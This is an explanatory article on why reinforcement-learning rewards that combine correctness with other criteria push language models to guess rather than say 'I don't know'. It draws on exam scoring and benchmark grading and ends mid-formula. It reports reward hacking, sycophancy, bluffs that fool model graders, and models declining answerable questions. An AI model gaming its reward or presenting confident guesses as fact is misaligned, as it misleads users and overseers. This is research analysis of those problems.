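# How a reward that combines several criteria can teach language models to guess rather than admit uncertainty

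## How language models are trained on a reward, and what guessing and abstaining mean

A large language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, each time picking a likely continuation of the text so far. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of writing. They then adjust it by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses, some procedure scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of response more common. The score, called the scalar reward, is a single number that often combines several criteria, such as whether a response is correct, helpful and liked by users. Combining criteria in this way is one suspected reason why chatbots give confident answers to questions they cannot answer.

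In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026). ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude described an investment fund on the New York Stock Exchange, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong. One correct answer is PanGenome Graph Builder, a genomics tool that Garrison, Guarracino and colleagues developed to map the variation among many genomes (*Building pangenome graphs*, 2024). Each chatbot could instead have replied "I don't know" or asked where the user had come across the acronym.

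Models with about the same amount of knowledge can differ greatly in how often they guess, so ignorance can't fully explain their wrong answers. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. The two models differ in much besides their rewards, so the comparison doesn't establish what caused the difference, but it does show that a model can decline to answer when it doesn't know.

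### From predicting text to earning a reward

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. After each prediction, the training program adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, to give the token that came next a higher probability. The training text provides examples of fluent writing, but its statements aren't marked as true or false. The resulting model continues a question with what usually follows such a question, which is often an answer.

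Reinforcement learning works on whole responses. OpenAI described the loop in a May 2025 post about sycophancy, the tendency of a chatbot to flatter its user and agree too readily. With the PGGB question as the prompt, it would run like this:

1. The training program gives the model the prompt.
2. The model writes several responses. They differ, because it picks its words partly at random: some may name a gene tool, some an investment fund, and one may be "I don't know".
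3. A scoring procedure assigns each response a reward.
4. The program changes the parameters slightly, so that responses like the high-scoring ones become more probable and responses like the low-scoring ones less so.

The loop then repeats with other prompts. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports 10,400 such steps for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental reasoning model, with 512 responses in each, or more than five million scored responses. This procedure doesn't require the model to have a motive. Guessing becomes more common if responses that contain guesses tend to outscore the alternatives, and less common if they don't.

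What a model learns therefore depends largely on where the score comes from. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses and say which they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those preferences, and its prediction serves as the reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic checker scores the responses. The reward is usually 1 if the response contains the correct answer and 0 otherwise, as stated in *Discounted Beta-Bernoulli Reward Estimation for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026). The checker can compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with a stored solution, or run the code written for a programming task on test cases.

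Guo and colleagues used both kinds of reward to train the finished model, DeepSeek-R1. Rules scored mathematics, code and logic, while reward models scored general requests. The preferences behind the reward models came partly from another language model rather than directly from people. To build 66,000 training pairs for the helpfulness reward model, the team had that language model judge each pair four times and kept only the pairs with a clear winner. They didn't use reward models for the reasoning tasks because such models make reward hacking more likely, which means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. Even for general requests, they used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, since using them for longer could lead to hacking.

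The two sources of reward score "I don't know" differently. A checker that looks for the correct answer gives it 0, the same as a wrong answer. A reward model could give it any score on its scale, depending on the preferences it was trained on.

DeepSeek's training also used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), whose arithmetic matters for guessing. The program samples a group of responses to the same question, 16 in DeepSeek's case, and subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward. It divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards to determine how strongly to make that response more or less likely. Other terms limit the size of each update and keep the model close to a reference copy of itself.

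Suppose that a checker gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, and that of 16 responses, four are right, eleven are wrong and one is "I don't know". The average reward is 0.25, so each right answer gets a push of about +1.7 and every other response, including the abstention, gets about −0.6. Now suppose that none of the 16 is right. Every reward then equals the average, and *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that a group whose scores are all alike contributes almost nothing to learning, however many of its responses were wrong. The "I don't know" therefore gains no advantage over the fifteen wrong answers. Abstaining is discouraged when any guess in the group happens to be right, and neither encouraged nor discouraged when none is. This is the training-time counterpart of a result that Kalai and colleagues prove for exams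 marked right or wrong.

### Abstentions, guesses and hallucinations

A model might get a question about the birthday of someone its training text never mentions. "I don't know" is an abstention, a response that declines to answer because the model is unsure. "September 10", stated flatly, is a confident guess with about a 1 in 365 chance of being right. If the date is wrong, the answer is also a hallucination, a plausible falsehood that the model presents as fact. A correct date would still be a guess, but a scorer that checks only correctness would give it the same score as an answer the model knew. "Possibly September, but I really am not sure" is a hedged answer, which gives the user some information and marks it as doubtful.

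Some hallucinations involve no guessing in this sense. A model may put a high probability on a wrong answer, perhaps because the same error recurs in its training text. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, call these "honest mistakes" and argue that only more knowledge can remove them. A reward for admitting uncertainty wouldn't help much, because the model isn't uncertain.

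Hedged answers are harder to classify. Yona and colleagues treat them as a third option beside answering and abstaining. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, defines abstention as refusing to answer but describes it as a spectrum, on which "I can't answer, but I suppose it might be..." counts as partial abstention. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko and colleagues, 2025), a test of abstention, uses a language model as judge. Under the judge's instructions, "I am not sure" and other expressions of high uncertainty count as abstention, but a direct answer without sufficient caveats does not. The same hedged sentence could therefore be classified differently from one paper to another. This matters for training because a checker that only looks for the right answer somewhere in the response would give a correct hedged answer the full reward, while a stricter grader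 might give it none.

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. Unlike the other terms, it describes a whole set of answers. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) uses the example of a weather forecaster: it rains on about 30% of the days when a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain.

A model can be well calibrated and still abstain badly if it lacks discrimination, the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Yona and colleagues imagine a model that attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which questions to decline. Kalai and colleagues give a more extreme example, a model that has no calibration error because it answers every question wrongly and reports 0%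 confidence each time.

A model whose confidence doesn't fully separate its right answers from its wrong ones has to withhold some right answers to reduce its errors. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong. A right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one in about 71% of random pairings, which is within the range they found in published work on factual questions. To bring the error rate down to 5%, the model had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. A developer who wants a useful product has reason to avoid losing that many correct answers, so a reluctance to abstain isn't always the result of a scoring mistake.

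Models can also refuse for reasons unrelated to ignorance. Wen and colleagues list three grounds for abstaining: the question is unclear or unanswerable, the model lacks the knowledge, or an answer would conflict with human values such as safety. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, give contrasting examples. A model should decline to name the author of *Starlight Reverie* because the novel doesn't exist. It should decline to write a tutorial on picking the lock of a front door because someone might misuse it, even if the model knows how to write one. In the small models that Itai and colleagues examined, these two kinds of refusal have partly separate and partly shared representations. A high overall refusal rate is therefore a poor measure of whether a model admits ignorance. The problem of guessing concerns missing knowledge, so "abstention"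 without further qualification means declining for that reason.

### Why pretraining leaves gaps

Kalai and colleagues argue that even a large amount of training text with no errors and plenty of honest abstentions would leave a model uncertain about some facts. Spelling follows patterns, which a model can learn and apply to words it has rarely seen. But birthdays follow no pattern, so if a person's birthday is missing from the training text, the model can't work it out from other people's birthdays.

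Their central result for such arbitrary facts is that a pretrained model's hallucination rate is at least roughly the singleton rate, the share of facts in the training data that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of them. The reasoning goes back to an estimator by Alan Turing. When many items in a sample appear only once, the sample has probably missed many others of the same kind, and the share of items that appear once estimates how often the next draw will be something new. A model that answers birthday questions as readily as its training text does will therefore keep giving birthdays for people whose birthdays were not in its training data.

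The word "roughly" covers three corrections. In the formal version, with N training examples,

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

with probability of at least 99%. Here E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, 364 for a birthday. With a billion examples the first two corrections take off about one percentage point, so the 20% becomes 19%. With a million they take off more than 12 points, and the guarantee is a good deal weaker.

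The last term, δ, measures a kind of miscalibration. It is how far the model's probabilities for pieces of text depart from those of the text it learned from, and it doesn't depend on the confidence the model states. A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would never hallucinate, but its δ would be large. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero and so discourages this way of avoiding hallucination, but later training can still encourage it.

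Miao and Kearns tested the relationship on very simple language models, which predict each item in a list from the item before it. They drew 5,000 training examples from 20,000 film facts and varied how often the facts were repeated. The models hallucinated more when a larger share of the facts appeared only once. When they held that share fixed and gave some training examples extra weight, miscalibration increased and hallucination decreased, consistent with the theory. However, the bound gives only a minimum hallucination rate. Kalai and colleagues note that models have often invented book and article references, even though publications tend to be mentioned in many places. They suspect the cause is how a network stores such facts.

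Pretraining may still give a model a usable signal of its own uncertainty. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) gives a theoretical argument that ordinary next-word training should often produce calibration in meaning. This means that when a model gets the same question many times, how often it gives a particular answer should roughly match that answer's chance of being right. Calibration might survive RLHF or RLVR, but the argument doesn't extend to models trained with them.

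### One number for several criteria

If a pretrained model has gaps in its knowledge and some signal of where they are, reinforcement learning could in principle teach it to abstain there. Whether it does depends on which behaviors are rewarded, and developers want to reward many things. In the final training stage for DeepSeek-R1, Guo and colleagues added together a reward for reasoning, one for general requests and one for keeping to a single language.

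OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (December 2025), which proposes that a model report its own failings in a separate output, attributes much unwanted behaviour to combining several criteria in one reward. The reward has to cover correctness, helpfulness, compliance with product and policy rules, safety, and user preferences. When these signals interact, the company wrote, they can "accidentally nudge the model toward behaviors we don't want".

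Its first example is that some datasets reward a confident guess more than an honest admission of uncertainty. This is slightly odd evidence for a claim about combining criteria, because a checker that measures only correctness, giving 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, already rewards "I don't know" no more than a wrong answer. Guessing could therefore earn more reward than abstaining without any interaction among criteria. The claim also requires that helpfulness, user approval or policy compliance adds to the advantage of answering, or cancels a penalty for error that would otherwise have made abstaining worthwhile.

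## Exam-style scoring and when a guess pays

Examiners had to deal with guessing long before language models existed. When multiple-choice tests came into wide use, critics objected that students could earn points by luck. Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, explains the correction that examiners devised. With R right answers, W wrong answers and C choices per question,

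score = R − W/(C − 1).

A blank counts as neither right nor wrong. On a 50-question test with five choices per question, a student with 25 right answers, 12 wrong ones and 13 blanks scores 25 − 12/4 = 22. Someone who guesses blindly gets about one right for every four wrong, so the four quarter-point deductions cancel the point gained.

The SAT, an admissions test for American colleges, followed this rule until its redesign in 2016. The average gain from a guess depended on how many of the five options the student could rule out:

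- none: 1/5 × 1 − 4/5 × 1/4 = 0
- one: 1/4 × 1 − 3/4 × 1/4 = 1/16
- two: 1/3 × 1 − 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/6

The "guessing penalty" made a blind guess worth the same as a blank on average, and any real knowledge made a guess worth more. Frary notes an exception for students with a misconception, who rule out the correct option and then lose points by guessing among the rest.

The College Board (2014), which runs the SAT, announced that it would drop the deduction for wrong answers in favor of a "simpler, more transparent model" and encouraged students to answer every question. Inside Higher Ed reported that the deduction had drawn students into "strategy games" about when they had eliminated enough options to guess. Howard Wainer, a statistician who had spent 21 years at the College Board's main testing contractor, expected little to change. He recalled in *Musing About Changes in the SAT*, published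 in Chance, that scores with and without the deduction were almost perfectly correlated. But the deduction probably deterred some blind guessing, which only adds noise to a score, and Wainer saw no good argument for encouraging it.

### Students who leave too much blank

Early instructions for these tests told students not to guess if they were unsure. As Frary recounts, the psychometrician Frederick Davis objected that students who ignored this advice would outscore equally able students who followed it. Suppose a student can rule out one of the four choices on each of 15 questions but knows nothing more. Guessing would get about 5 right and 10 wrong, for a score of 5 − 10/3, or 1⅔ points more than leaving them all blank. Later instructions encouraged students to guess whenever they could rule out at least one choice.

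Many students still left questions blank. In surveys that Frary cites, some wrongly believed that random guessing would lower their score. In other studies, test-takers did better than chance when they went back and answered questions they had skipped.

*Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess* describes an experiment with practice questions from SAT history tests. With no penalty for errors, every participant answered every question. With a penalty, women skipped significantly more questions than men, although the two groups knew the material equally well and were equally confident. Differences in attitude to risk explained less than half of the gap. Among people with the same knowledge, those who skipped questions did significantly worse.

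The score on a test with a penalty therefore reflects caution as well as knowledge. Ravesloot, Van der Schaaf and colleagues (2015) measured both influences in *The don't know option in progress testing*. They gave 337 Dutch radiology residents 100 true-or-false questions on which wrong answers lost a point and "don't know" answers did not, then 100 similar questions on which only right answers counted. The second score, which they used as a measure of knowledge, explained 27% of the variation in the first score, beyond what training length and a few other background factors explained. The use of "don't know" explained a further 8%. Scores were also more reliable with the penalty, with a standard measure of consistency at 0.74, compared with 0.62 without it.

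A much larger Dutch dataset suggests the same thing. *The Effect of the Question Mark Option in Progress Testing* (van Wijk, Donkers and colleagues, 2025) followed 5,914 medical students whose schools switched from a test with a "don't know" option to one without it. Among students with equal scores on the old test, those who had left more questions blank generally did better on the new one, so the old test had apparently underrated them. The effect was about twice as strong among first-year students as among fifth-years, and it varied considerably between students.

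Findings of this kind have led some researchers to reject penalties altogether. *To Guess or Not to Guess* (1993) endorses counting only right answers, partly because that rule is robust to differences in test-takers' motives and in how well they judge their own uncertainty. This seems reasonable for exams, where the examiner wants to rank students by knowledge and their willingness to leave blanks is a nuisance. But a false answer can harm a chatbot's user, so the willingness to say "I don't know" is part of what makes a chatbot good. The 8% that counts as contamination in a medical exam would therefore be worth measuring in a language model.

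### Why right-or-wrong grading never favors "I don't know"

Most tests of language models count right answers only. Under such binary grading, a correct answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, abstentions included. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is then never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the question. They call the result Observation 1, and the argument is short:

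1. The test-taker doesn't know the answer key, but has some belief about how probable each possible key is.
2. The expected score of a response is the probability that the key marks it correct. For an abstention this is zero, since every key gives abstentions 0.
3. Every possible key accepts at least one response. The probabilities of being correct, added up over all responses, must therefore come to at least 1.
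4. The number of plausible responses is finite, so at least one of them has a probability above zero. That response has a higher expected score than abstaining.

The probabilities of the 365 possible birthdays add up to 1, so some date has at least a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Guessing that date has an expected score of at least about 0.003, while "I don't know" scores zero.

The proof makes no assumption about how the model works or whether its confidence is accurate, so it also covers models with web search. However, it shows only which response is best, not how strongly training pushes a model towards it. Suppose a training program samples 16 responses to a birthday question, 15 of them random dates and one an abstention. In about 96% of such groups no date is right, so the abstention scores no worse than the guesses. In the other 4%, the group arithmetic that DeepSeek used gives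 the abstention a push of about −0.26, compared with −0.6 in the earlier example where four of 16 answers were right. Binary rewards therefore discourage abstention much more when the model partly knows the answer than when it has no idea.

### How large a penalty makes abstaining worthwhile

A deduction for errors changes the result. Let a correct answer earn 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L, and let p be the probability that the model's best guess is right. Guessing has an expected score of

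p × 1 − (1 − p) × L,

which is above zero when p(1 + L) > L. So the model should answer only if

p > t, where t = L/(1 + L).

This t is the guessing threshold. The last column of the table follows a guess with a 60% chance of being right as the penalty rises.

| Error penalty L | Guessing threshold t | Expected score of a guess with p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 |
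| 9 | 0.9 | −3.0 |

The old SAT had L = 1/4, which gives t = 1/5, the chance of guessing correctly among five options. Frary's formula always sets t to the chance of a correct blind guess, because its purpose is to make blind guessing neutral. This limits the exam analogy. A question like "What does PGGB stand for?" has no list of options, and a blind guess has almost no chance of being right, so the formula would give a penalty close to zero. A penalty meant to prevent hallucinations has to be based on the harm that a wrong answer does.

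That harm varies by situation. Kalai and colleagues point out that getting an elevator's capacity limit wrong matters more than expanding an acronym wrongly, and that overstating the limit is worse than making a small mistake while helping a student revise. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but they don't assign the numbers needed to set a particular threshold. The formula also assumes that only correctness counts, and any extra reward for giving an answer lowers the threshold.

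A grader can give credit for abstaining instead of penalizing errors. If a correct answer earns 1, an abstention t and a wrong answer 0, answering is better when p > t, the same condition as before. Subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t turns this scheme into the one with penalties. With t = 0.75, the scores 1, 0.75 and 0 become 1, 0 and −3, which is the L = 3 row of the table. *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, a review of scoring methods, traces to 1951 an exam rule that gives 1/n of a point for each omitted question with n options. For five options that is 0.2, which equals the old SAT's threshold.

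People may still respond differently to the two schemes. *On the strategic equivalence of multiple-choice test scoring rules* shows that the schemes are equivalent only for test-takers who care about their average score and not about risk. In DeepSeek's training method, the schemes are equivalent apart from rounding, because the method standardizes rewards within each group. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, therefore doesn't change how strongly training pushes the model toward or away from each answer.

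### How the leading evaluations grade abstentions

Kalai and colleagues looked at four prominent leaderboards, most of which they visited in June 2025, and found ten evaluations behind them. Nine give no credit for "I don't know":

- GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR are multiple-choice tests, and BIG-Bench Hard combines multiple choice with exact matching of answers.
- Omni-MATH and the hardest level of the MATH set compare the model's answer with a stored solution.
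- IFEval checks whether a text obeys instructions such as a ban on commas.
- SWE-bench runs a proposed software repair through tests, so a broken repair and an honest "I couldn't fix this" both fail.
- Humanity's Last Exam asks 2,500 expert-level questions and reports accuracy as its main result.

The tenth, WildBench, has language models grade responses to real user requests on a scale from 1 to 10. Its rubric assigns 3 or 4 to a response that doesn't help the user in a meaningful way, and 5 or 6 to a fair response with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues conclude that "I don't know" may get 3 or 4 because it doesn't solve the user's problem, and so score lower than an answer containing falsehoods. They base this on their reading of the rubric and report no test in which WildBench's graders scored actual abstentions. If they are right, WildBench matters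 more than the other nine for the question of combined criteria, because its single score for helpfulness and accuracy can place an abstention below a wrong answer, while a binary test gives both the same score.

Language models used as graders sometimes mark long, incorrect answers as correct, even in mathematics, so a bluff can earn points despite being wrong.

Exceptions exist outside the ten. In the Bias Benchmark for QA, the correct answer to many questions is that the text doesn't give enough information. For example, one question describes a Christian and a Muslim running from a bombing and asks who probably planted the bomb. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has published a "net score" for Claude Opus 4.6, in which a wrong answer cancels a right one (L = 1). The review is also more than a year old, and one of its four leaderboards stopped updating in 2025. It shows that binary grading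 was the norm among the best-known tests of that time, but not that every developer relied on those tests.

### What accuracy hides

Scores on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions on which OpenAI compared two of its models, depend heavily on the penalty for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues ran both models again on all 4,326 questions. Their exact figures differ from those OpenAI published in 2025 but follow the same pattern. The last three rows of the table give scores per 100 questions, with L points subtracted for each wrong answer.

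| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| Unanswered | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Score with L = 0 | 16.0 | 20.6 |
| Score with L = 0.25 | 10.8 | 1.4 |
| Score with L = 1 | −4.8 | −56.2 |

o4-mini was 4.6 points more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it also made 56 more errors per 100 questions. GPT-5-mini therefore ranks first once L, the penalty for a wrong answer, exceeds 4.6/56, or about 0.08 of the credit for a right answer.

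If the penalty L is raised to 1, a program that replies "I don't know" to every question would score zero and beat both models. GPT-5-mini scores below this program once L exceeds about 0.77. A penalty can correct the ranking of two models while revealing little about whether either is useful, so the share of questions a model answers needs to be reported alongside its score.

GPT-5-mini was less accurate than o4-mini in the ordinary test because it declined questions that o4-mini guessed at, not because it had less knowledge. When Kalai and colleagues stated in the prompt that only correct answers earned credit and that the model should make its best guess, GPT-5-mini left 1.5% of questions unanswered and got 21.8% right, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini.

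### From a benchmark score to a model's behavior

Observation 1 concerns a test-taker who wants a high score. A language model doesn't see the leaderboard, and a benchmark result isn't normally the reward in its training. So the exam explanation is incomplete without an account of how the score affects the model.

Binary scoring encourages guessing most directly when it is the training reward. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards often gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so the model trains under the rule that Observation 1 describes. DeepSeek's reasoning training worked this way for mathematics problems. A better leaderboard would not remove this pressure to guess unless developers also changed the reward.

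Kalai and colleagues put more weight on an indirect route. They argue that developers in effect optimize for scores when they choose data, architectures and algorithms, and again when they choose which model to release. The first choice seems more important because it shapes every later model. To illustrate this, they had four leading models answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This check reduced errors in all four models but also reduced accuracy, so a team that kept only changes that raised accuracy would have rejected it.

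That account of how good repairs get lost is plausible, but Kalai and colleagues don't trace any released model's guessing to a decision that someone made because of a benchmark. Their own example counts a little against a strong version of the claim, because OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it was slightly less accurate than o4-mini on this test. Leaderboards may explain a general tendency to guess, but they can't explain why one of these models declined to answer about 24 times as often as the other, since the same leaderboards were in use when OpenAI built both. That difference must come from how OpenAI built and trained the two models. The reward is one thing that can produce such a difference. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing the reward for abstaining shifted the balance between accuracy and wrong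 answers.

### Whether a model has to know what it doesn't know

Binary grading gives even a model with no sense of its own uncertainty an incentive to guess, because the best policy is to answer every question.

Fixing this is harder, because the model must be able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. If a model is right 25% of the time and can't tell which answers are right, its best policy is to answer everything when the penalty L for a wrong answer is below 1/3, and nothing when L is above 1/3. No penalty will get this model to answer only the questions it knows.

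GPT-5-mini seems to have some ability to tell which questions it can answer correctly. Without the instruction to guess, it was right on 43% of the questions it answered. When told to guess, it answered about 62 more questions per 100, but its accuracy across all questions rose by only 5.8 points. If it did about as well on the questions it had answered before, it was right on roughly 9% of the additional ones, so it had mostly declined questions it would have got wrong.

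Asking a model the same question several times gives a cruder signal of uncertainty, since a model that had learned the answer would repeat it. OpenAI's 2025 preprint of the same work describes asking DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and telling it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for such signals inside ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Before a model wrote anything, they compared its strongest tendency to begin an answer with its strongest tendency to begin an abstention. Some of the questions had no definite answer, and others came with a passage that lacked the necessary information. In random pairings of an answerable and an unanswerable question, the tendency to answer was stronger for the answerable one about 81% of the time.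 But the models leaned towards answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions. A small separate program that read some of the models' internal components made the right choice 12.2 percentage points more often.

Nguyen and colleagues describe this as a failure of control rather than of knowledge. That fits the exam explanation, because the model has information that the question is unanswerable but answers anyway. However, their separate program also cut the number of answerable questions wrongly declined by a factor of 2.5. The models had therefore been declining too often as well as guessing too often, and a simple push towards guessing would not cause needless abstentions. A question whose answer is missing from a passage also differs from one about a fact the model never learned. The experiment shows that the signal is often present and that models use it badly, but not whether reward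 is the reason.

### Objections to the exam explanation

The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* is a largely sympathetic review that raises two serious doubts. One is that a model can't admit to unknown unknowns, the gaps in its knowledge that it doesn't detect. In a well-known riddle, a boy's father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon who says "he is my son" is the boy's mother. If the riddle is changed so that the mother dies, the surgeon is obviously the father, but some models still answer that the surgeon is a second mother. These are "honest mistakes" in Yona and colleagues' sense, because the models apply a familiar pattern to a question it doesn't fit.

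Part of this criticism is consistent with the preprint, which lists unfamiliar questions among the causes of error, along with mistakes in the training text and problems too hard to compute. But OpenAI maintains that hallucinations aren't inevitable, because a model can abstain when uncertain, and Vempala, one of Kalai's co-authors, said in a talk that later training could in principle bring them down to zero. Both statements are true in the limited sense that a model could avoid hallucinating by declining every question. For a useful model, the critic is right that some confident errors will remain however abstentions are scored. The proof can't establish how many hallucinations are confident errors, which would have to be measured.

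The other doubt, raised by The Algorithmic Bridge, is whether companies competing for customers would adopt a scoring method that takes effort and makes their products' flaws more visible. Kalai and colleagues see the same obstacle, which is why they want to change the popular tests and not just add new ones about hallucination. The preprint compares guessing with a chatbot's overuse of the word "Certainly". A single test can cure that overuse because dropping the word doesn't lower scores on other tests, whereas giving up guesses lowers scores on nearly all of them. This explains why one more hallucination test would achieve little, but not who would persuade leaderboard operators to change their scoring, or companies to accept a lower headline score in the meantime.

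OpenAI argues that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer, however large the model or good its search. It is responding to people who expect the problem to disappear as models improve, since a model that is always right has no need to abstain. Better models do have fewer questions to guess on, but binary grading still rewards guessing on those that remain.

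A reader of The Algorithmic Bridge criticized the paper, summing it up as "it's not the technology that's broken, it's the evaluations". That isn't quite fair, because half of the paper's theory is about errors that arise in pretraining, before any test. But the complaint has some merit, since developers can choose a different reward for training whatever leaderboards measure, and those who set the rewards also know how often their models guess.

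## Combining several criteria into one reward

The exam formula for when guessing is worthwhile assumes that only correctness counts, but a chatbot's reward usually includes scores on other criteria. Combining these scores into a single number is called scalarization.

The usual method is a weighted sum. For n criteria with scores r₁ to rₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ,

combined reward = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ.

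The weights determine how large a gain on one criterion must be to make up for a loss on another. If correctness has a weight of 1 and helpfulness a weight of 0.5, a gain of 0.2 in helpfulness makes up for a loss of 0.1 in correctness. Training uses only the total. With equal weights, a correct response with a helpfulness score of 0 has the same total as a wrong response with a helpfulness score of 1, so training reinforces both equally.

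Some methods adjust the weights during training, or compute a separate parameter update for each criterion and then merge the updates. But most pipelines combine the criteria into one score with fixed weights, according to *MGDA-Decoupled*. The paper proposes an alternative because fixed weights can lead to too little improvement on criteria that are harder to optimize.

### How a side reward lowers the guessing threshold

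Criteria other than correctness may score an answer differently from "I don't know". Let D be the side reward for answering, which is the extra reward these criteria give an answer over an abstention, whether or not the answer is right. In a weighted sum, each criterion adds to D its weight times the difference between the two scores. As an invented example, suppose a reward model scores a fluent answer 0.8 and an abstention 0.2. If this score has the same weight as correctness, D is 0.6. With half the weight, D is 0.3. The scores that real graders give to admissions of uncertainty have to be measured.

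The effect on the guessing threshold is a simple derivation from the exam formula, not a published result. With L again the error penalty and p the chance that the best guess is right, a guess now has an expected reward of

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L + D,

while an abstention earns 0. Answering therefore pays when

p > (L − D)/(1 + L).

The middle column of the table gives this threshold for an error penalty of 1. The last column gives the penalty needed to make a model abstain whenever its chance of being right is below 75%.

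| Side reward D | Guessing threshold with L = 1 | Penalty L for a threshold of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 0.35 | 4.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 5.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 7 |

If the model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly, then with L = 1 and no side reward, a guess has an expected reward of −0.4, and the model does better to abstain. A side reward of 0.6 raises the expected reward to +0.2, so the model does better to guess. Once D is as large as L, guessing is better than abstaining, however unlikely the guess is to be right.

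To restore a threshold t, the penalty has to be

L = (t + D)/(1 − t).

The side reward adds D/(1 − t) to the required penalty, so the increase is larger when the developer wants a more cautious model. A D of 0.6 raises the required penalty from 3 to 5.4 for a threshold of 0.75, and from 9 to 15 for a threshold of 0.9. A developer who overlooked the side reward and set L to 3 would get a threshold of 0.6 instead of 0.75.

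Combining criteria isn't harmful in itself, because D can also be negative, in which case the other criteria favor abstaining. For example, a policy rule might deduct points for unsupported medical claims. If D is −0.2 and the correctness checker gives no penalty for errors, the threshold is 0.2, so the model does better to abstain on any question where its chance of being right is below 20%. Binary grading alone would never make abstaining worthwhile.

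The formula also assumes that right and wrong answers get the same side reward. A grader who can recognize errors does less harm. Suppose the helpfulness score gives right answers 0.6 more than an abstention, but scores wrong answers the same as an abstention. With L = 1, a right answer earns 1.6 and a wrong one −1, so the threshold is 1/2.6, or about 0.38. If wrong answers also get the extra 0.6, the threshold drops to 0.2. So most of the harm comes from what the other criteria give to wrong answers.

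### Questions the model can't answer

Under binary grading, guessing already has a higher expected score than abstaining, so a positive D doesn't change which response is best. But it can greatly increase the advantage of guessing, especially on questions the model has almost no chance of answering correctly. When the model guesses a birthday at random, correctness adds about 0.003 to the expected reward. A side reward of 0.1 is about 36 times as large, so nearly all the incentive to guess would come from criteria unrelated to whether the date is right.

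The group arithmetic that DeepSeek used strengthens this effect. In the group of 15 random dates and one abstention, usually no date is right. If only correctness counts, such a group has no effect on the model. With a side reward of 0.1, each wrong date scores 0.1 and the abstention scores 0, which gives each date a push of +0.26 and the abstention a push of −3.9. In the earlier example with four right answers out of 16, the push on the abstention was only −0.6.

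A side reward of 0.01 would have the same effect as one of 0.1, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out a similar loss of information when developers add up several rewards. In their example, a model gives two responses and a grader scores each on two yes-or-no criteria. If one response meets neither criterion, training reinforces the other equally strongly whether it meets one criterion or both.

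The birthday example is extreme because it gives every date the same side reward. A real reward model would probably score some dates slightly higher than others, perhaps because of their wording, and this variation would weaken the push against abstaining. If those scores had a standard deviation of 0.1, the abstention would get about −0.9, which is still a stronger push than in the example with four right answers.

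An error penalty discourages guessing on such questions. With L = 1, guessing a birthday at random has an expected reward of about −0.99 before any side reward, so D would have to be almost 1 to make guessing the better choice. A side reward of 0.6 changes the best response from abstaining to guessing only where the model has a 20% to 50% chance of being right. Side rewards therefore matter most on these uncertain questions when there is a penalty, whereas with a binary correctness score they matter most on questions the model has almost no chance of getting right.

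### Which criteria improve during training

The threshold shows which response earns more, but not what happens to each criterion as training proceeds. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, derive a rule for this. It uses covariance, which is positive if two scores tend to be high for the same responses and negative if one tends to be high where the other is low. For a small update,

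change in a criterion's average score ≈ η × covariance of that criterion with the combined reward,

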